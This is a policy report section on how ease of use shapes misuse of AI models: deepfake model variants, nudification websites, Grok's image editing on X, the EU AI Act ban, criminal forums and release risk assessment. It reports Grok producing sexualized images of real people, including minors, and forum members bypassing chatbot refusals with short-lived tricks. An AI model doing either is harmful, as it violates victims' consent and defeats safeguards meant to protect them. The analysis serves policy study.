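Almost all the people in these trials and release histories had legitimate purposes. The best record of how difficulty of use affects people who mean harm concerns sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated sexual images of real people who haven't consented. Since 2022, skilled people have been able to make them with downloadable image models. Websites then began making them for customers, and in December 2025 a large social network let its users make them by replying to a photograph. The models also improved over this period, so ease of use was not the only change.

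### Downloadable models of particular people

An ordinary image model usually can't draw a recognizable picture of someone who isn't famous. A user can get around this by fine-tuning the model on photographs of that person, and can then share the resulting variant.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted these variants on a popular website for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 variants that they labelled as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

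Some makers used about 200 photographs, but many reported using as few as 20. According to one video tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from tutorials and model descriptions and didn't test them. They conclude that a consumer laptop is enough, but few laptops had 24 GB of graphics memory. The 15 minutes also probably doesn't include the time a beginner would need to install the software.

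Most users didn't have to do any of this, because 2,804 people had done it for them. On average, each uploader's variants were downloaded about 5,300 times. Half of the uploaders shared only one variant, while one person uploaded 975. Tips from other users totaled roughly $1,500, so few uploaders can have been motivated by them. As with llama.cpp, a small number of volunteers removed a shared barrier for a much larger group.

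Uploads of model variants jumped in August 2024, when a company released an open-weight image model that made better pictures and was cheaper to customize. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 variants a month. The timing suggests that easier fine-tuning contributed, but the upload counts don't distinguish its effect from that of the better pictures.

The counts also don't show how many variants people used for sexual images. Uploaders labelled 14.5% of them "sexy" and fewer than 1% with an explicit term. The website prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. Hawkins and colleagues examined models on two websites by hand and found 2,083 variants of real people, 96% of which depicted women. One would expect such an imbalance if much of the demand was sexual.

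Most of the variants depicted people with some public following, although one person in the collection had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone who wanted images of a classmate or colleague would rarely find a variant ready to download. They had to collect photographs and train a new variant for each victim.

### Websites that do the work

A website can remove this remaining work, because the customer only uploads a photograph and the company's computers alter it. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied an anonymous message board where people request and share such images. They write that these services "substantially lower the technical barrier".

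The service was cheap from early on. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, quote a spring 2023 advertisement from a criminal forum that offered one picture for $1 or 90 for $75. They argue that people paid because the safeguards on mainstream image generators worked well enough to stop most of them from making the pictures themselves. They suggest tracking the price to see how well safeguards work, which would be difficult because competition and cheaper computing also lower the price.

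NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found more than 38 million visits to the ten leading websites in October 2026. Downloads of the celebrity variants had averaged about 570,000 a month up to the end of 2024. The figures are two years apart and not directly comparable, because a visitor may leave without making an image, while someone with a downloaded variant can make thousands. Even so, the gap is so wide that the websites probably reached many people who would never have installed an image model.

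Customers also hear about these services without looking for them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found 53 different app names in 256 Reddit posts. It also tracked referral links, which identify who sent a company a customer, usually so that the company can reward that person.

Other websites save the user the step of finding a photograph. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an image-altering tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. The study's main finding, that deepfake pornography affects one in six women members, includes search results for pages that no longer exist or may never have contained an image. Eight members, all women, had manipulated images of them online at the time of the study.

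These websites depend on ordinary internet companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 of them, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided the sign-in for 53. In May 2025, a deepfake forum with more than 650,000 users closed after a service provider cut it off. Companies can thus restore some of the difficulty of using a hosted service, though one forum's closure doesn't show that its users stopped.

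### Grok on X, December 2025 to March 2026

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok the ability to edit images. Grok has a public account on the social network X, so a user could reply to somebody's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same conversation.

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate an image, and distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single public post did all of this.

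Within weeks, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualized images of real people, including minors. In early January, Bloomberg reported thousands of undressed images an hour. At 5,000 an hour, Grok would produce a million in just over eight days, so the two estimates are roughly compatible. This is only a loose check, because Fontana and colleagues cite both without explaining how anyone sampled the images or decided which to count.

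The episode is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how difficulty of use affects misuse. People had been able to commit the same abuse for about three years, and then it suddenly became easier for everyone on a very large network. The number of images was enormous, which is hard to explain unless many people who had not bothered with the older tools used this one.

However, several things changed at once. Hughes and colleagues write that xAI had explicitly promoted the generator as allowing sexual content with very few restrictions. Users could see other people's requests, so they learned what to type and may have come to see such requests as normal. Some probably wanted to humiliate the victim in public, which a private tool wouldn't have let them do. The estimates also count images, not people, and nobody knows how many users had already made such images elsewhere.

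X responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop users from depicting real people in revealing clothing. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that X's changes didn't apply to Grok's built-in assistant, so determined users may have switched to it.

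Fontana and colleagues studied what happened afterwards by collecting about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as suspicious, and a person reviewed them all. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had produced it. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture.

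The real share could be higher. The researchers had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, possibly because X had removed them. If all of those images were abusive, the share would be about 5.8%. The team also checked only 100 of the conversations that the AI model had not flagged, which is too few to rule out several hundred missed cases among the other 47,000.

Grok was clearly still producing these images two months after the restrictions. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before January, so it is unknown whether the restrictions reduced the abuse. The percentage of images that were abusive would also be a poor measure of the change. If the subscription requirement had cut all image-making by 90%, abusive images included, that percentage would still be 3%, although the number of abusive images would have fallen to a tenth.

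The remaining 1,526 cases of abuse came from 839 users, and the nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of them. This fits the theory that friction drives away casual users first, but the same few people may have accounted for just as large a share in December. The sample also included only part of each person's activity, so some people who appear once may have been frequent users.

About 23% of the people depicted were private individuals. This figure is very rough, because the AI model's classifications of people by public role matched those of human reviewers only 52% of the time. Still, victims clearly no longer had to be famous enough for a volunteer to have trained a model variant to depict them.

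### A European law about ease of use

The Grok episode led members of the European Parliament to call for a ban. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, so the European Commission could investigate X, but a separate image-altering app might fall outside it, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. Lawmakers therefore added a ban on nudification apps to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

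The AI Act's new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under the conditions reproduced in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the law if it intends the system to generate such material, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it.

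The second condition extends the ban well beyond finished apps to any image editor or chatbot that readily does this. It also makes difficulty of use a legal test. On a plain reading, the rules apply as follows.

| Case | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website that sells sexual images made from customers' photographs of other people | Yes | This is its purpose |
| General image editor that makes them on request and has no adequate safeguards | Yes | The output is foreseeable and needs no significant modification |
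| General image editor with safeguards that reliably prevent them | No | The provider has taken adequate measures |
| Open-weight model that can make them only after substantial retraining | Probably not | The user must modify it significantly |
| Person who makes them at home for private use | Apparently not, though other laws may apply | The AI Act exempts personal, non-professional users |

The last row relies on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban is therefore aimed mainly at companies that supply easy-to-use tools, and much less at the people who use them.

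The open-weight case is the least certain, because the conditions don't specify how much modification is significant or who has to do it. The first person to fine-tune a model on someone's photographs does a fair amount of work, but once they publish the variant, the next user only has to download it. A regulator who considers the first person's effort would not act against the model's developer, while one who considers the next user's effort might. The uploader might be liable for publishing a variant intended for sexual images, but the ban applies to AI "systems", and a file of weights that needs other software to run may not count as one. Shultz and colleagues recommended in October that the rules also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, so they evidently didn't think the ban clearly covered them.

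The ban also doesn't cover all of the abuse on X. Fontana and colleagues counted requests for revealing clothes and suggestive poses, and many of the resulting images would show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity.

Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a website with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000. This is a weakness because, according to Shultz and colleagues, most of the harm takes place on small websites, often outside the EU.

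On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading websites were still online in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. If app stores and social networks remove links and advertisements, the websites that stay online will be harder to find. But only about a sixth of the October visits came from the EU, so most of the traffic would continue even if the ban worked perfectly there.

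Fontana and colleagues cite one discouraging precedent, a study that found activity on three forums didn't fall after the United States introduced a law against such images. Members of a forum on the subject are likely to be more committed than the average website visitor, so the European ban could still deter casual users.

### What offenders on criminal forums took up

Hughes and colleagues found a very different pattern in cybercrime. They searched a large archive of underground forums and collected 97,895 conversations about AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They later added a smaller sample that ran to 10 July 2026.

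Forum members were very interested in chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. They asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. The apparent developers of one such product eventually closed it, admitting that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results from the open-weight model it was built on.

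Forum members had more success with ordinary commercial chatbots, mostly for routine programming. AI also helped people who already ran high-volume schemes, such as websites filled with junk articles to earn advertising money, fake social media accounts, and romance scams. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

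Several things put offenders off:

- They already had ready-made attack scripts, which were easier to use than a chatbot.
- Someone who couldn't program couldn't tell which part of the AI's code had failed.
- The chatbots refused many requests. After late 2024, tricks for getting around the refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week.
- The tricks kept working on open-weight models that people ran themselves. But members found these models weaker and slower, and they needed expensive hardware.

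Experience with open-weight models is rare direct evidence that difficulty of use deters people with criminal purposes. Refusals by commercial chatbots pushed them toward models they could run themselves, but the hardware requirements and lower quality of those models then discouraged them. Neither the refusals nor the drawbacks of open-weight models would have been enough alone. If a strong open-weight model had run easily on a cheap laptop, the refusals would have mattered much less.

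Ease of use probably mattered more for sexual deepfakes than for fraud and hacking because a deepfake is complete once the model produces the image. A tool that makes the image easily therefore removes nearly all the work. A fraudster or hacker also has to find victims, avoid detection and collect the money. Writing code seldom held them back, and they could often copy it from someone else. In terms of the theory's simple rule, the easy image tools were far better than the alternatives most people had, while an AI that writes attack code was only slightly better than a free script.

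This explanation may not hold for stronger models. Epoch AI reported GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox three months after the forum data ends, and those attacks were not copies of old scripts. A criminal who can pay for such attacks could exploit flaws that have no ready-made script.

The forum evidence is also biased toward failure. Anyone can join these forums, so they attract beginners, and a person with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful tool would normally have produced a visible trade in guides and services, as earlier tools did. That argument is reasonable for the open market but much weaker for closed groups and governments, which don't need to buy or sell anything on a public forum.

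### Misuse that leaves no record

Researchers can most easily count misuse that happens in public. They could study Grok because it posted its pictures on X, and estimate the websites' traffic because millions of people visited them. A person who makes the same images at home and keeps them leaves no trace after the download. Some of the apparent link between ease of use and misuse may therefore exist because easy tools are easier to observe.

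An image or a fraudulent email also rarely shows which model produced it. The websites don't have to disclose which models they run, so the traffic figures can't show how much of the harm depends on open-weight models, or how much would have happened if nobody had released them.

The record is least informative about rare and severe harm, such as a biological attack by one capable group. Fontana and colleagues could estimate a rate from 1,526 cases, but nobody can estimate the rate of such attacks because the record contains none. If released models had created a 5% chance of an attack in each of the past four years, the probability of seeing none would still be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With a 20% yearly chance, it would be about 41%.

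## How release risk assessments treat difficulty of use

Past misuse can't show how likely a rare catastrophe is, so developers and governments try to judge a model's dangers before its release. They consider who might misuse the model, what it would help those people do and how much harm could follow. Most of the main guidance on these assessments mentions the hardware, skill or tools needed to use a model, but it varies widely in how it treats them.

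### What the documents say about hardware, skill and tools

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, finished by independent experts in July 2025, gives these developers one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

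The chapter addresses difficulty of use in several places. Developers should consider how much computing power people will have when they run the model, which tools the model can reach, how they plan to release it, and the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". But in their tests, they must use the best available methods to bring out the model's abilities, and do so at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The tests therefore assume a capable user, and difficulty of use affects the risk assessment only later, when the developer estimates how likely harm is.

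Difficulty of use plays no part in the code's rules on theft. Developers must protect their model weights from theft unless somebody has already published a more capable model. Suppose a company has an unpublished model that runs on a laptop and is slightly less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public and has 2.8 trillion parameters. If a thief put the company's model online, many people who cannot run Kimi would gain nearly the same abilities. Yet this part of the code would not have required the company to protect it.

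The U.S. standards agency NIST published the draft guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) through its AI Safety Institute. Under these voluntary guidelines, developers should estimate how many malicious people there may be, what tools they already have and which barriers would still stop them. Developers should also allow for attackers who could spend more or less effort on the model than the testers did. Testers should find the lowest level of access that allows harm. The levels run from limited use of a hosted service to possession of the code and weights, so a person who has the files but no machine to run them counts as having full access. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the guidelines in January 2025, the month the draft came out.

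In *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA) wrote that it was unclear how a model's size or a user's expertise changed the risk of someone building a weapon. It thought hackers might not want to spend time and energy updating methods they already had. It also cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Anyone with the skill and hardware to fine-tune that model could therefore remove its safeguards cheaply.

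Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further and scored difficulty of use. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), they identified 1,131 AI tools for biology and chose 57 of the most advanced. They rated each tool's potential for misuse, maturity and availability, then combined the ratings. Thirteen tools, more than 60% of them open source, fell in the highest category of concern, and 15 fell in the next. A tool can be available but hard to run, so the availability rating captures only part of the difficulty. The maturity rating probably captures some of the rest.

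When OpenAI assessed the risks of its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025, it deliberately assumed that difficulty of use would not stop an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it added only a little to what existing open-weight models could do.

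A test like this gives a rough upper limit on how dangerous users could make a model. If specialists with ample computing power can't make it dangerous, the developer doesn't need to estimate how many amateurs could run it, although better methods may later bring out more of its abilities. The test is less helpful when the specialists succeed, because the developer then has to estimate how many real attackers have the same skills and computing power.

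Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 allowed assessors to consider an attacker's costs and whether the attacker could obtain computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. But as Özcan and colleagues point out, Meta then released its most advanced models with open weights and published no assessment of them under the framework. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models' hardware requirements had influenced the decision to release them.

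The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, emphasizes that nobody can recall open weights, that users can remove the safeguards, and that the developer can't see what people do with them. It emphasizes these properties more than difficulty of use, and its warnings about them apply equally to a model that runs on a phone and to one that needs a server.

| Treatment of friction | Where it appears |
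|---|---|
| Leaves it out | The international report's main warnings about open weights; the European Commission's exemption from the rules on theft |
| Assumes it away | OpenAI's gpt-oss study; the model tests in the EU code |
| Mentions it but can't measure it | NTIA's 2024 report |
| Counts it in the estimate of risk | The EU code's risk estimates; the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft; Meta's framework |
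| Gives it a score | The RAND Europe index that Zakaria describes |

The EU code appears in three rows because it treated friction differently at each stage. It also lets a company express a risk as a probability or as a word such as "moderate", so two companies could give the same barrier very different weight without either breaking the rules.

### Why an assessor might count it

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published an argument that supports counting friction, although they were writing about risk more generally. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they proposed that assessors estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. A person who wants to write fraudulent emails, for example, could already use a closed model or write them by hand. They found that existing research was too thin to establish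 the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. The NIST draft uses the same measure:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The estimated risk of releasing a model depends partly on how many people can use it to cause harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk of bioterrorism into six factors, including the number of actors with the resources and intent, their chances of success, and the deaths from an epidemic. In this kind of risk model, an error in the number of actors changes the final estimate by the same proportion. If 1,000 people would misuse an AI model but only 20 can run it, an assessor who ignores difficulty of use gets an estimate 50 times too high, assuming all 1,000 would be equally likely to succeed. The developer might then withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

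Counting difficulty of use can make a release look riskier. Suppose a company publishes a small model that can do only what a much larger open-weight model already does. An assessor who compares only abilities will find no marginal risk. But if the larger model needs a $256,000 set of GPUs and the new one runs on a gaming card, the release gives those abilities to many more people. The surge in sexual deepfakes after Grok made them easy to produce is the best evidence that ease of use matters.

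Parameter count is an imperfect guide to risk. Özcan and colleagues observe that some of the ten most downloaded text models are about 400 times larger than others, and suggest treating size as a rough sign of capability. But larger models also tend to be harder to run, so fewer people can use them. A rule that becomes stricter only as models grow would be least strict for the smallest models, which almost anyone can use.

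### Objections and replies

Özcan and colleagues give the most common reason for caution: open weights have "no undo button". A developer that relies on high hardware costs to keep people out can do nothing when someone shrinks the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. On this view, an assessment has to cover the whole time people will have the weights, including the years after every barrier has gone.

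Someone who favors counting friction can reply that the added risk may end sooner than that. If another company publishes an equally capable and convenient model a year later, the original release adds little risk from then on, so its marginal risk is concentrated in the first year, when friction is greatest. But every developer can use this reply, and each may excuse its own release by pointing to the next one while the combined risk keeps growing. Whether the reply works depends on how likely the other company was to publish anyway, which outsiders rarely know.

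Another objection is that tools become easier to use faster than assessors expect. In a slide headed "Technical complexity ≠ Safety", Zakaria explains that the risk from a biological tool changes when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI that can plan and repeat experiments. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, expects people to send biology questions to agents, which will run the specialist tools and explain the results in ordinary language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining an agent with a biological tool may create abilities that testers would miss if they examined the two separately.

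The trials of coding agents support this view for installation and repair, but not for hardware. An assessor could therefore treat difficult software as little or no barrier to use, but still count the cost of a server as one, allowing for falling prices and smaller models.

Solaiman and colleagues raised a different problem, that high costs shut out researchers with small budgets as well as malicious users. This affects whether the release is worthwhile, even if the estimate of harm is correct. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) shows how much this can matter.

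Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Anthropic could not rule out this ability for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Using Greenblatt's figure of around 30 million deaths from COVID-19, an increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some pandemics that are much worse than COVID-19.

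Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that the benefits of publishing probably outweigh these deaths. Safety researchers outside the big companies could modify and inspect the models, and the public would better understand what AI can do. Both would help reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, which Greenblatt puts at roughly 30%. Greenblatt does not advocate for or against releasing models at this level, because the benefits are so uncertain and the number of deaths so large. For models that could greatly speed up AI research or spread copies of themselves, Greenblatt expects open release to be harmful.

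The essay also estimates how much added difficulty could reduce risk. Greenblatt suggests that developers remove dangerous virology from the training data. A terrorist could train the model on it again, but the extra trouble and the poorer result might reduce the risk to a half or a third. These figures are guesses, with question marks in the original. Removing the virology data would also leave most other research unaffected, whereas the need for a costly server is far less selective. It would stop some terrorists, but also some of the safety researchers whose work is Greenblatt's main reason to publish. An assessor who lowers the estimate of harm because the model needs such a server must therefore also lower the estimate of its research benefit.

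Rating a release as less risky because the model is hard to use could also reward bad behavior. A developer could make a release look safer by leaving out instructions, publishing tangled code or refusing to help the volunteers who write inference engines. A milder version of this problem arose when Google cited its internal tools as a reason for withholding the code for its breast-screening system.

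An assessor can avoid most of this problem by crediting only barriers that are expensive for the developer to create. Few companies would train a model ten times larger than necessary just to make it hard to run, because they would have to pay to train and run it. Poor documentation deserves no credit, because it costs nothing to produce and one user can make up for it by publishing a good guide.

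### A barrier that halves every six months

An invented example shows how much the fading matters. Suppose a barrier stops 98% of would-be misusers on release day, and the share it stops halves every six months. After t months, the share is

0.98 × 0.5^(t/6)

To find the average over three years, add up the protection across all 36 months and divide by 36:

(0.98 × 6 / ln 2) × (1 − 0.5⁶) / 36 ≈ 0.23

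| Period | Share stopped at the start | Average share stopped | Equivalent complete delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 98% | 53% | 6.4 months |
| Second year | 24.5% | 13% | 1.6 months |
| Third year | 6% | 3% | 0.4 months |
| All three years | 98% | 23% | 8.4 months |

Over three years, the barrier prevents as much misuse as blocking all users for about the first eight months and none after that. An assessment that applies the 98% figure to all three years overstates the protection about fourfold.

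The error in the remaining risk is much larger. Suppose ten people try to misuse the model each month, or 360 in three years. An assessor who treated the day-one figure as permanent would predict that about 7 of them will get it working, but the true number is about 277, or 38 times as many. An assessor who ignored difficulty of use would predict 360, which is only 30% too high.

In the first six months, however, 60 people try and about 18 succeed, so ignoring the barrier overstates the risk more than threefold. This would matter to an official deciding how urgently to prepare defenses.

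The result also depends heavily on how the barrier weakens. The table compares three barriers that each stop 98% of people on release day.

| How the barrier weakens | Average share stopped over three years | Equivalent complete delay |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears after 11 weeks, as when someone publishes a port | 7% | 2.5 months |
| The share it stops halves every six months | 23% | 8.4 months |
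| The share it stops halves every two years | 61% | 22 months |

Measured rates of decline in hardware prices can guide the choice, but halving the price doesn't necessarily halve the share of people kept out.

The calculation treats all would-be misusers as equally dangerous, but the 2% who get through on the first day are probably richer or more skilled than the others. If each of them were ten times as likely to succeed in doing harm, the barrier would stop 98% of the people but prevent only about 83% of the harm on release day. The calculation also assumes that people who fail never try again. Anyone who tries again the next year adds to the later numbers.

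An eight-month delay is useful only if defenders act during it, and Pilz and colleagues warned that defenders may not be able to do much in biotechnology.

### Controls that a developer chooses

Developers can deliberately restrict who uses a model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, proposes sorting biological tools into four levels of risk and sets out who may use each one. Its central idea is that a hosted service needs less strict checks than a download, because the host can watch what people do and step in.

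| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

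At the low level, a developer might check an email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution. At the medium level, it might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At the high level, it would also check the project, for instance through grant documents.

Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies and further interviews with 15 people for their proposed framework, but they haven't tested how many malicious users its checks would stop. Their interviewees also described drawbacks. Small organizations have to pay for hosting, lawyers and staff to check applicants. The checks tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could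 cost them funding.

Deliberate controls burden honest researchers too, but a host can make some access easier, as ColabFold did for biologists without a GPU.

Even this framework relies on difficulty as a safeguard in one case. Carter and Butchello accept that a developer can publish code and training data but withhold the weights if retraining the model would be prohibitively expensive. That barrier weakens too, as Righetti and colleagues estimate that the cost of training AlphaFold 2 may already have fallen steeply.

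In a staged release, a developer first gives access to a small group, watches what happens and then widens access. The European Commission's code lists this among its examples of safety measures, along with initially withholding the weights. The developer can stop at any stage until it publishes the weights.

| | Managed access | Staged release | Accidental friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is stopped | People who fail checks on their identity or purpose, including some honest ones | Everyone outside the current group | People without enough money, skill or patience |
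| Whether use is visible | Yes on a hosted service; mostly not after a download | Yes on a hosted service, until the weights are public | Not to the developer |
| Whether the developer can adjust it | Yes, though it can't take back downloaded copies | Yes, until the weights are public | Hardly; it can make use easier but not harder |
| How long it lasts | As long as someone pays for it and nobody leaks the model | Until the developer moves to the next stage | Until someone publishes a fix, or hardware becomes cheap enough |

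Difficulty of use has one advantage that the table doesn't show: it limits access without needing staff, even for people who would lie on an application form. But it doesn't distinguish between good and bad intentions, so it can stop a poor doctoral student while letting a wealthy criminal through. A competent identity check should usually do the opposite.

Managed access is also less secure once approved users can download the model, as Meta found when the original LLaMA leaked. For tools at the two highest levels, Carter and Butchello want licences that forbid users to pass the model on. A licence alone would probably not have stopped the LLaMA leak, but they also suggest systems that let researchers work with these tools' weights on protected computers without copying them.

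### Ignore it, date it or test it

The easiest policy for an assessor is to ignore difficulty of use and assume that anyone who wants the model can run it. This policy suits harms that one competent group could cause, and developers cannot easily manipulate it. But it treats a model that needs a server as accessible as one that runs on a laptop, which makes little sense for fraud or harassment.

An assessor can count difficulty of use as reducing risk, but only for a limited time. The European Commission's code already covers most of this approach. Developers must list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For a large model, those conditions might include the release of a version that fits on one gaming graphics card, or a hosted service that offers the model without checking its customers. Developers must also update their report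 when the computing power or tools available to the model change materially, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a similar plan for biology. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and is building a system to track new tools and reassess how accessible they are. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) offer a repeatable method for judging how biological risk changes as technologies mature and spread, though they want a wider range of experts to contribute to it.

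An expiry date is less useful for open weights than for a hosted service, because if a review finds too much danger, the only possible responses are warnings and better defenses. The developer therefore has to ask before release whether the risk will be acceptable once the model becomes easy to use. A barrier that lasts eight months is useful if defenders will be ready by then, but otherwise it only postpones the harm.

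The third option is to test how difficult the model is to use. Before publishing, a developer could give outsiders exactly the files and instructions it intends to release and ask them to get the model running. Some teams should have a coding agent but no programming experience, and others should have skilled engineers and a modest budget. The developer would record how long each team took, what it spent and whether the finished model worked properly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice on red teams, groups that act as attackers, would apply with little change. The institute recommends a clear task, a measure of success and resources comparable to a real attacker's.

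A test with only a few teams can show that a barrier is weak, but it is much less able to show that one is strong. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of writing a missing port. The chance that at least one of five test teams succeeds is then about 5%, so all five would probably fail. After release, 500 equally capable teams might try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

Per-user barriers are easier to test because each new user faces the same work. If 18 of 20 beginners with an agent install the model in an afternoon, the developer has good reason not to count installation as a barrier. If all 20 fail because they can't afford the hardware, the result reflects current prices and is weak evidence about next year's. Repeating the test every six months, with newer agents and the best smaller version of the model available, would let assessors measure how fast the barriers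 decline instead of inventing a rate.
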